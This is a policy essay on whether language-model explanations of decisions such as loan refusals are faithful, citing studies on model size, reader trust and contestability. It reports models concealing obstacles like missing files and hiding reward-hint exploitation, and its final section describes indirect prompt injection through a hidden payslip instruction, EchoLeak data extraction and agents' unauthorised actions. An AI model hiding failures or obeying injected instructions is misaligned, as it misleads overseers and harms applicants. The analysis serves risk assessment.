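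Other training can have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues rewarded models only for results, not for disclosing how they reached them. Some models learned to exploit hints that led to a reward, but Young reports that they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Commercial models haven't improved steadily in this respect either. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests concern what happened during a task, which is easier to report than why a model reached a decision. It is also easier to check, because a supervisor can learn about a missing file from the computer's records, whereas no record shows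 why a language model refused a loan.

### The legal standard

The EU's highest court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to the person who asks. Average gains are weak evidence that a particular account meets that standard. If a lender's model behaved like the commercial ones in Mayne and colleagues' test, 58 to 88 of every thousand letters explaining its loan refusals might be highly misleading, and the lender would not know which. This is only a rough estimate, because the test did not use loan refusals and checked each explanation against a similar case rather than the model's internal workings. A letter that passed one such comparison could also fail another. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

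The lender can do better by testing each refusal with counterfactuals. It could remove one fact at a time from the file, such as the applicant's debts or her employment history, and report any removal that changes the answer. This works on a rented model because it needs only inputs and outputs. Each version of the file must be run many times, since language models don't always give the same answer twice. With ten facts and the 50 responses per version that Matton and colleagues collected, one applicant would require 11 versions of the file and 550 responses. The test would still miss reasons nobody thought to test and some that depend on several facts at once.

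A letter based on these results would be much more likely than a self-explanation to describe the procedure actually applied. But its reasons would come from the lender's experiments, and the lender could run the same experiments on its old credit model. That model gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run.

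## Whether larger models explain themselves better

If larger models gave truer explanations, explanation requirements would push a lender that had already decided to use a language model towards the largest and most powerful ones available. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites some work that found larger models more faithful and other work that found more accurate models less faithful. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the tests measure.

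### Editing a text to reverse the answer

The strongest recent evidence for large models comes from Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on two tasks, which were judging whether a film review is positive or negative and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each trial had three steps:

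1. The model classifies a text.
2. It makes a small edit that should reverse its own answer.
3. It classifies the edited text.

For example, a model might label a review negative, change "dull" to "engaging", and then label the new version positive. The edit is a counterfactual explanation because it implies that "dull" decided the original answer. Kalyvas and colleagues count the edit as faithful if the model's answer flips. The table gives the percentage of edits that were faithful, averaged over the three prompts they tried.

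| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 4.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 45.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 90.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 26.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 73.7 | 84.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 80.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 87.3 | 93.6 |

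The correlation between size and success was 0.87, where 1 would mean that success always rose with size. On average, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the answer. For Llama on film reviews, that share rose from 33% in the smallest model to 50% in the largest.

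Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own predictions. They may be right, but a model can also pass this test just by understanding the text. Anyone who reads English can tell that changing "dull" to "engaging" makes a review more positive, without knowing how a particular model classifies reviews. A very small model might also fail for reasons unrelated to explanation. If it answered "negative" to nearly everything, even a perfect edit would not flip its answer.

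### Why the trend cannot continue

Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which at 12 points each add up to about 70 points on a 100-point scale. The largest Qwen model already reversed its answer on about 94% of sentence pairs, so it could not gain another 12 points.

Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a curve that avoids this problem. In that version, each doubling in size doubles the odds of success, so a success rate of $p$ becomes

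$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A model's success rate would rise from 5% to about 10%, from 50% to 67%, or from 94% to only 97%. The average of 12 points per doubling therefore combines large gains in the middle of the range with small ones at either end.

Even this curve overstates the gains for some of the largest models. Qwen gained nothing on either task between 32 and 72 billion parameters. Llama gained nothing on film reviews between 8 and 70 billion, though it gained 25 points on sentence pairs. Sentence pairs often require changing who did what, while a film review may need only a few new adjectives, so extra size seems to keep helping for longer on harder tasks.

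### A prompt that improved appearances

One of the three prompts told the model to list the words responsible for its answer and then change only those words. This prompt kept the text closest to the original in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. It also gave the best match with the evidence people had marked in 15 of 20. A reviewer would probably have preferred these explanations.

Kalyvas and colleagues report that the prompt made the explanations less faithful, but their detailed results are more mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, it lowered the success rate in 9 of 20 combinations and raised it in the other 11. Compared with a prompt that kept the original classification in the conversation, it lowered the success rate in 13 combinations.

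The pattern is clearest in the three largest Qwen models, where the word-listing prompt had the lowest success rate of the three prompts on both tasks. With the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, switching from the plain prompt to the word-listing prompt raised the share of edits in human-marked passages from 43% to 60% but lowered the success rate from 92% to 82%. A developer who chose between these prompts by how sensible the explanations looked would have picked the less faithful one.

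### Edits that are too large

If changing the input as a model suggests flips its decision, that shows only that the change was big enough. Suppose a language model rejects a loan applicant who uses 85% of her credit card limits, but would approve her at 50%. She asks what would have changed the decision, and it answers that using 0% would have. That is true, but following it would mean paying off far more debt than she needs to. The answer also reveals little about how this model decides, since almost any lender would be more likely to approve an applicant with no card debt.

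Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how far models overshoot in this way. Their measure is

$$\text{excess} = d(x, x') - d(x, x_{\min}),$$

where $x$ is the original case, $x'$ is the model's edited version, $x_{\min}$ is the closest version that really flips the answer, and $d$ is the distance between two cases. If utilisation is the only input and runs from 0 to 1, the applicant's explanation has an excess of 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50.

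Finding $x_{\min}$ requires knowing the model's answer to every possible case. The researchers therefore built three small datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, that contained every combination of two to four features. They asked seven models to classify each case and edit it to reverse the answer.

OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time, but its average excess was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. An excess of 0.50 is half the distance between the two most different cases in the dataset. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over \$1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

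Asking for the smallest possible edit cut the models' average success rate on the income data from 97% to 36%, because most edits were now too small to change the answer. The loan applicant might be told that 80% utilisation would be enough, pay down her cards to that level and be refused again. No model found the exact smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

Neither more capable models nor models that reasoned at length before answering were clearly better at explaining themselves. In a separate test, o3 always picked the nearest of four cases, so arithmetic was not its obstacle. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It calculated distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answers, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success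 rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in other cases.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The results of Kalyvas and colleagues are inconclusive on this, because they measured closeness by how much of the original text survives. They did not look for the smallest edit that would have worked, which is close to impossible to find in free text. Film reviews may also hide the weakness, since a model can replace "dull" with its opposite without being able to identify the point at which its classification would change.

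A lender that tells applicants what would have changed a decision should still find this out by rerunning its model with changed inputs, whatever the model's size, because the model's own estimate of the change needed is likely to be too large or too small.

### What the other size studies measured

In the broadest study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that, within each family, larger models explained their answers more faithfully. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. A faithful model should mention words that changed its answer more often than words that did not. Faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the underlying task.

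Even a large model's explanation could omit an odd influence on its answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B read about a man sweeping the ground and someone entering a building, and had to say whether the man was outdoors. It first rated it almost certain that the text left this open. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" led it to give a 94% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but didn't mention "greyish".

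Siegel and colleagues warn that their questions mostly test common sense. On such questions, a competent model's real reason is often the one a person would find plausible. A larger model could therefore score well by answering correctly and giving the usual human reason, without any special knowledge of itself. Consistent with this, models that imitated human-written explanations scored about as well overall as models trained to follow instructions, though the pattern varied by dataset.

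Matton and colleagues tested models on questions where the plausible reason for an answer could differ from the real one. On social bias questions, the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.62 and GPT-4o at 0.56. On medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. This is weak evidence that larger models are worse, because the developers have not published the models' sizes and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. On social bias, GPT-3.5's range is 0.42 to 1.00 and GPT-4o's is 0.24 to 0.86. But the results show that a more advanced model isn't reliably more faithful when it has learned not to state certain reasons.

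An older finding that larger models are less faithful concerns a different property, whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers that models gave with and without written reasoning. It took an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning had not determined it. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion.

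A large model can get a poor score on this test because it can find the answer without writing out the steps. Someone who is asked for 264 + 964 may do the sum mentally and then write out the steps for a reader. Those steps didn't produce the answer, but they could still correctly describe how to reach it. On addition problems, Lanham and colleagues found that models relied less on written steps as the problems got easier or the models got larger.

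Very small models can also keep the same answer for a trivial reason, such as a preference for option A. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) corrected for such preferences, and the high unfaithfulness scores of less capable models became low. This strengthens the suspicion that the measure mostly tracks how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. That ability matters to a supervisor who wants to control a model through its reasoning, but measuring it is little help in judging whether a refusal letter names the right factors.

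### Where the gains level off

The simulatability study described earlier measured how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers. It covers both small models and recent commercial ones. The table shows the share of the observers' errors that each model's explanations eliminated.

| Family | Scores, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
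| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Qwen 3 improved with each increase in size, but the last doubling added less than two points. All of Gemma 3's gain came between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The commercial models show no consistent trend, although their sizes are not public. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly and that the link with size no longer holds past "a modest capability threshold". Extra reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2.

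Gemma 3 4B scored best of the 18 models, but its lead is partly due to how the score is calculated. Observers predicted Claude Opus 4.5 more accurately than Gemma 3 4B before seeing any explanation, so there were fewer errors for its explanations to remove. With explanations, they were right 81.2% of the time about Gemma 3 4B and 81.4% of the time about Claude Opus 4.5, so a person relying on either would have been about equally well informed.

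The average also hides a serious weakness on moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made observers' predictions worse. A hospital might find a small Gemma model's explanations good enough for heart disease but dangerously misleading for deciding who should receive scarce treatment.

Misleading explanations follow a similar pattern. In both Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the share of explanations that misled all five observers fell by about half between the smallest and largest models, reaching the level of the commercial models.

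Developers who want good self-explanations therefore have reason to avoid the smallest language models, but little reason to choose the largest. In these tests, most of the improvement came somewhere between 4 and 32 billion parameters, with Llama's results on sentence pairs as the main exception. Models of that size are still general-purpose, so the five-claim argument partly holds, but the need for good self-explanations doesn't push developers anywhere near the most powerful systems. They may still need a stronger model to read images accurately or do the task itself.

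### Training small models to explain

A developer might try to close the remaining gap by training a small model to imitate a large model's rationales. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) tried this in *RSAT* with questions about tables. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 sample answers written by Claude Opus 4.5, in which each step cited the table cells that supported it.

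The models learned the format almost perfectly, but the cells they cited mostly failed to support the text. The researchers had checked only that the samples were well formed, not that each citation supported its claim. The researchers then let the models write their own answers and rewarded them for correct results and supporting citations. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the cited cells support the text.

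| Model | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.97 |

Larger models still scored higher, but Qwen came close to the maximum score at 3 billion parameters and Llama at 8 billion. The same software assigned both the rewards and the final scores, so the models may partly have learned to produce what it scores highly. The measure, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call "faithfulness", checks whether the cited cells support the answer, so a model could score well even if it reached the answer without using those cells.

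Rationales written by a large model or a radiologist also describe someone else's reasons. A small model needs examples based on its own behaviour to learn to report its own. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, built such examples for two models with 8 billion parameters. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and says that Jordan wanted to help. The researchers add the word "secretly", and the model now says that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions "secretly". If the word had not changed its answer, it would have earned the reward by leaving the word out.

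The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that mentioned 80% of those and 20% of the others would score 0.6. Before training, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 both scored close to zero. After training, Llama 3.1 scored 0.54 on inserted words and 0.66 on hints about what a user or teacher believed, while Qwen 3 scored 0.40 and 0.61.

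Models that were only shown which insertions had mattered learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had affected them, but still left the word out of their explanations. The rewards taught models to disclose it, and the skill carried over to new sets of questions. Doi and colleagues, whose models learned to name the words that had decided their outputs, also saw signs of improvement in explanations longer than one word.

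The training transferred much less to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.18 on hints about people's beliefs, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A lender could train its model to disclose when a broker's note had influenced a decision and still get no disclosure about an applicant's religion. Cheah and colleagues also used each model's original decisions to set the rewards, so part of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting to match the original ones. The results still show that a fairly small model can get much better at disclosing a kind of influence that its developer anticipated and trained for.

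### Parameter count and capability

Most of these comparisons are between models in the same family. Across families, parameter count predicts much less well how well a model explains itself. On sentence pairs, Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model reversed its own answer about as often as Llama's 70-billion-parameter model. On film reviews, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model did as well as Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model. Siegel and colleagues also found large differences in task accuracy between families at the same size.

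Training also improves from year to year, so a new small model can match an older one many times its size. If explanations improve up to 14 billion parameters in one model family, that threshold may be too high for the next. Training after the initial stage also seems to improve explanations without any change in size. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of a single model, Olmo 3, and its explanations appeared to become more faithful as this later training went on. A lender would learn more by testing a few candidate models on its own loan files than by comparing their parameter counts.

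## What explanations do to the people who read them

Explanation requirements rest partly on the assumption that people who see the reasons for a decision are more likely to notice when it is wrong. Experimenters can test this by giving people advice from a model that sometimes makes mistakes, with and without reasons. Reasons that inform people should lead them to follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, while reasons that merely persuade will lead them to follow both more often. An overall average can hide this difference because most of the advice is usually right.

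### Showing people the model's concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested models that decide from named concepts with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Some participants sorted legitimate emails from fraudulent ones, and others told two species of sparrow apart. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for birds. Participants each classified ten items, eight of which the model got right, and received no feedback on their answers. The table shows the share of correct answers at four levels of support.

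| Support | Emails (363 people) | Birds (342 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and visible concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts the user could change | 83% | 83% |

The model alone would have scored 80%. Showing people the model's concepts did not significantly raise their overall accuracy in either task, compared with showing them only its label. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The overall averages imply that both groups scored about 87% when the model was right, so the first group's extra scepticism barely lowered its accuracy on those emails.

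In the bird task, the benefit came from following good advice. When the model was right, people's accuracy was 74% without help, 85% with the label and 90% with visible concepts. When the model was wrong, no form of support significantly changed their accuracy.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy in the bird task to 86%, significantly above the label-only group, mainly because the remaining people were misled less often by the model's mistakes. Those who remained may just have been more careful, although the same exclusion made no difference in the email task.

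Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and actively use them. The email result fits this poorly, because the clearest improvement in catching errors came in this more familiar task, with vaguer concepts, among people who could not change them. That improvement was only just statistically significant. The researchers had checked by hand that every bird concept was visible and correctly labelled, so a model with unreliable machine-made concepts might help less.

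### Text and heat maps for clinicians

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues compared written and visual explanations in an early experiment with 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant examined 80 chest X-rays with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation for a quarter of the X-rays, a heat map for another quarter, text for another and both for the rest. One classifier supplied all the advice, though participants believed they were using four different models.

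On average across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text did the most harm when it described the X-ray fairly accurately but the diagnosis was wrong. Participants were then about 10% more likely to agree with the mistake than if they had seen no explanation.

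They still liked text best, and thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text. The combination worked best when sound advice came with accurate explanations and bad advice came with poor ones. Heat maps are not a dependable remedy, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

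### Explanations from language models

Kayser and colleagues used a model trained on sentences from radiology reports, but more recent experiments have used general-purpose language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati had 125 high-school graduates judge answers to maths and science problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares plainer and richer displays of advice that was right 75% of the time.

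| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Factual questions: answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Factual questions: answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Maths and science: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Maths and science: argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Maths and science: arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
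| Maths and science: full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Plainer display | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Richer display | 77.4% | 64.6% |

People accepted so many wrong answers to the factual questions partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

One-sided explanations and the richer display made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but increased their acceptance of right answers by more. They can therefore improve decisions overall when a model is usually right, even though they make people worse at catching its errors. Showing sources or arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept wrong answers, perhaps because it gave them something to weigh against the model's claim.

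Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations and chains of thought as persuasive but not informative. In their results, however, every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than the answer alone did. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used a task closer to a credit decision. They gave 320 people short tables of facts and asked them to predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied predictions, and most participants also saw its written explanations. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow GPT-4o significantly more often but did not make their answers more accurate. Much of the extra reliance was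 on predictions that were wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people catch a language model's errors on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones when they saw its explanation, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the answer. This is likely because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A refused loan applicant can't check the explanation in her letter the same way, because she can't see how the model treated her file.

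### Why readers miss the errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures. They gave each of 800 people one piece of reasoning and asked whether it contained an error. The share who said yes was 69% when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% when it included an invented detail, and only 39% when it left out an important step. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still reported an error.

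People's trust in the model closely followed whether they agreed with its verdict. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" barely changed agreement or trust, but they cut the odds that a reader would report an error by almost 40%, apparently because they made people check less.

The low rate for omissions is worrying because unfaithful explanations often mislead by leaving something out. Park and colleagues' participants could also check the reasons against a picture, which a loan applicant can't do.

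Readers are also bad at judging whether an explanation reveals how a model works. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the chains of thought and 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written those arguments after the answer existed.

Many people don't check the evidence even when it is one click away. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Many also missed contradictions within the explanations. One explanation contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about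 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which make the share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent.

Experts who do examine the evidence can still be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, read a language model's answers with their citations, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

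When physicians had started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already persuaded may have read the citations more generously.

Feedback can make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied less on unreliable models once they learned the right answers, although reliance in one experiment began at 83%. A radiologist may eventually learn from a patient's later tests that the advice was wrong, but a refused loan applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid.

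### Whether stronger models are more misleading

If more capable models write more convincing explanations, their mistakes might be harder to catch, but the evidence for this is thin. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a comparison of 24 language models in which larger ones wrote more persuasive messages about American policy. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people with a financial incentive at persuading quiz-takers to choose a given answer, whether it was right or wrong.

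In both cases the models were trying to persuade. A model that explains its own unintended mistake is doing something different, and more forceful wording may not make its explanation more convincing. When Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to be extremely persuasive, people relied on it no more than when its wording was neutral. None of these studies ran a direct test, in which weak and strong models would explain the same wrong answers to different readers.

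Stronger models probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the few signs of error that readers notice, but they also make fewer errors. Suppose a weak model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and readers accept 60% of its errors, so 12 get through. If a stronger model is wrong in 10 cases, only 8 errors get through even if readers accept 80% of them. Fewer people would suffer from a mistake, but readers would be less likely to catch each mistake the model did make.

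### Using an explanation to challenge a decision

Defenders of explanation requirements can reply that the requirements are only partly meant to help people spot errors. The Court of Justice wants people to be able to challenge decisions, and an applicant can ask for a review without being certain that the refusal is wrong. She also knows facts about herself that the lender may have recorded incorrectly.

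In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can use explanations in this way. They asked 8,860 adults to accept or challenge five invented loan decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals. The algorithm had used incorrect data in one, relied entirely on a past debt collection in another, and ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000, in the third. The table shows how many people challenged each refusal.

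| Explanation | Incorrect data | Reliance on one factor | Relevant facts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Factors used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Factors, with details of the data | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Nearly everyone challenged the incorrect data. But the more people learned about how the algorithm decided, the less often they challenged its bad logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, but not whether the rule made sense. People who saw the rule also felt more confident in their ability to challenge decisions than people who saw only the data.

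This happened even though the explanations were faithful, so faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful for an appeal. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a poor one is better than none. The researchers used their own simplified model to determine which refusals were wrong, and no one went through a real appeal.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes between changing one's circumstances to get a different result and arguing that the decision was unjustified. Counterfactual explanations mainly help with the first. If a lender refuses someone because many people in her neighbourhood default, she may want to argue that her neighbours' debts should not count against her. Telling her that she would qualify at another address helps her make that argument only by revealing that the lender used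 her address. If a loan officer made the final decision, she also needs to know what the officer did with the model's recommendation, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out.

Even a good argument needs evidence and someone with the power to act on it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) identifies a separate way for appeals to fail, in which people receive an explanation but have no access to the evidence. It adds that people need clear standards, a forum and effective remedies. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders who challenge AI in court, cites earlier research in which plaintiffs lacked documentation and struggled to persuade courts to hear their cases.

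An unfaithful explanation can also misdirect an appeal. If a refusal letter cites an applicant's debts when her religion was the deciding factor, she will collect evidence about her debts. A reviewer who relies on the same letter may check only the debts, find the figures correct and uphold the refusal.

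## What risks a general model adds to a narrow task

A misleading refusal letter mostly harms the applicant who receives it. Replacing a scorecard with a general-purpose model could also cause harms unrelated to the letter. The model might leak another customer's file or follow an instruction that an applicant hid in a payslip. These harms arise within the lender's own deployment, and the lender can reduce them by setting the system up differently.

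If explanation requirements lead many firms to buy general-purpose models, the revenue could also help fund more capable and more dangerous ones, even if each buyer is careful. Researchers have measured many of the hazards within deployments, but the effect on demand is much harder to observe.

### One loan, three systems

Suppose a lender offers personal loans and must give reasons to the people it refuses. It could use any of these systems:

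- **A scorecard with template letters.** Staff copy figures from the applicant's documents into twelve fields.
- **The same scorecard with a small narrator.** The lender runs the narrator on its own computers. The narrator receives reason codes and numbers and returns text. It has no tools, so it can't search, send email or change records.
- **A frontier model**, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available. The lender rents it over the internet. It reads the documents, makes the decision, writes the letter and can act, for example by emailing the applicant or updating her file.

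| Hazard | Scorecard and templates | Scorecard and narrator | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Only errors in the data | Misstated factors, which software can check | Misread documents and untrue reasons, with nothing to check them against |
| Hidden instructions | No effect | Could spoil a letter, but not change a score | Could change a decision or trigger an action |
| Data sent to outsiders | No new route | No new route | Every file goes to the supplier, and tools add further routes |
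| Silent supplier updates | None | None while the lender keeps its own copy | Could change decisions and letters |
| Abilities useful for misuse | None | Few | Many |
| Testing | Almost complete | Complete for scores, by sample for letters | By sample only |

The frontier model in this comparison does far more than is needed to meet an explanation requirement. The lender could give it only the reason codes and have it write the letters, which would remove most of the hazards of reading documents and using tools. A lender that hands over the whole job is more likely to be doing so for convenience than to meet the requirement.

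### Invented content and hidden instructions

A letter template can't invent a reason, though it will repeat a wrong figure that someone typed in. Small language models that write the letter without special training invent or reverse reasons quite often, but the lender has the right numbers and can reject a letter that contradicts them.

A frontier model can misread the information it is given. If it reads a monthly income of \$3,100 as \$1,300, it will base both the decision and the letter on the wrong figure, so the two will be consistent despite the error. Strong models still misread images that people find easy. The model may also fail to mention that it could not open a document, as OpenAI models have done with missing files. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

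A language model receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of tokens, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An applicant could exploit this by hiding a sentence in a payslip that instructs the model to approve the loan, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The attack doesn't work on a scorecard, because its income field takes only a number. A narrator could be vulnerable if the lender passed it free text, such as an employer's name typed by the applicant, but at worst it would produce a strange letter.

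In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 language models working as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%.

Newer models resist better, though not completely. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI gave that model a score of 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for resisting instructions in outside content. If the second figure meant that each hostile document had an independent 2.87% chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ documents would work is

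$$1 - 0.9713^n,$$

which passes 50% at $n = 24$. A fraud ring could submit 24 applications in an afternoon. Some models are far weaker. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a success rate of 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, apparently for attackers allowed 15 attempts.

Applicants can cheat without prompt injection, since a convincing forged payslip would fool all three systems. But a forgery can only get them a loan, while a hidden instruction might make an agent do anything the lender has given it permission to do.

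### Leaks and supplier updates

One added risk is that the model sends data to outsiders. Cross describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use hidden instructions to extract data without the user doing anything. A loan agent with access to customer files and email could be vulnerable in the same way. Towards AI's *Actual status of AI agents safety* reports that in a test on Gray Swan's platform, 17.1% of attacks aimed at breaching confidentiality succeeded, as did 15.9% of those aimed at prohibited actions. Cross cites an IBM estimate that breaches caused by prompt injection cost \$5.89 million on average.

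Agents sometimes send messages they shouldn't, even when no attacker is involved. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents and classes 73 (2.0%) as unauthorised communication and 622 (17.2%) as destructive actions. The complaints show that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but they don't give a failure rate, because they are unverified, a language model sorted them into categories, and people rarely post about agents that behaved well.

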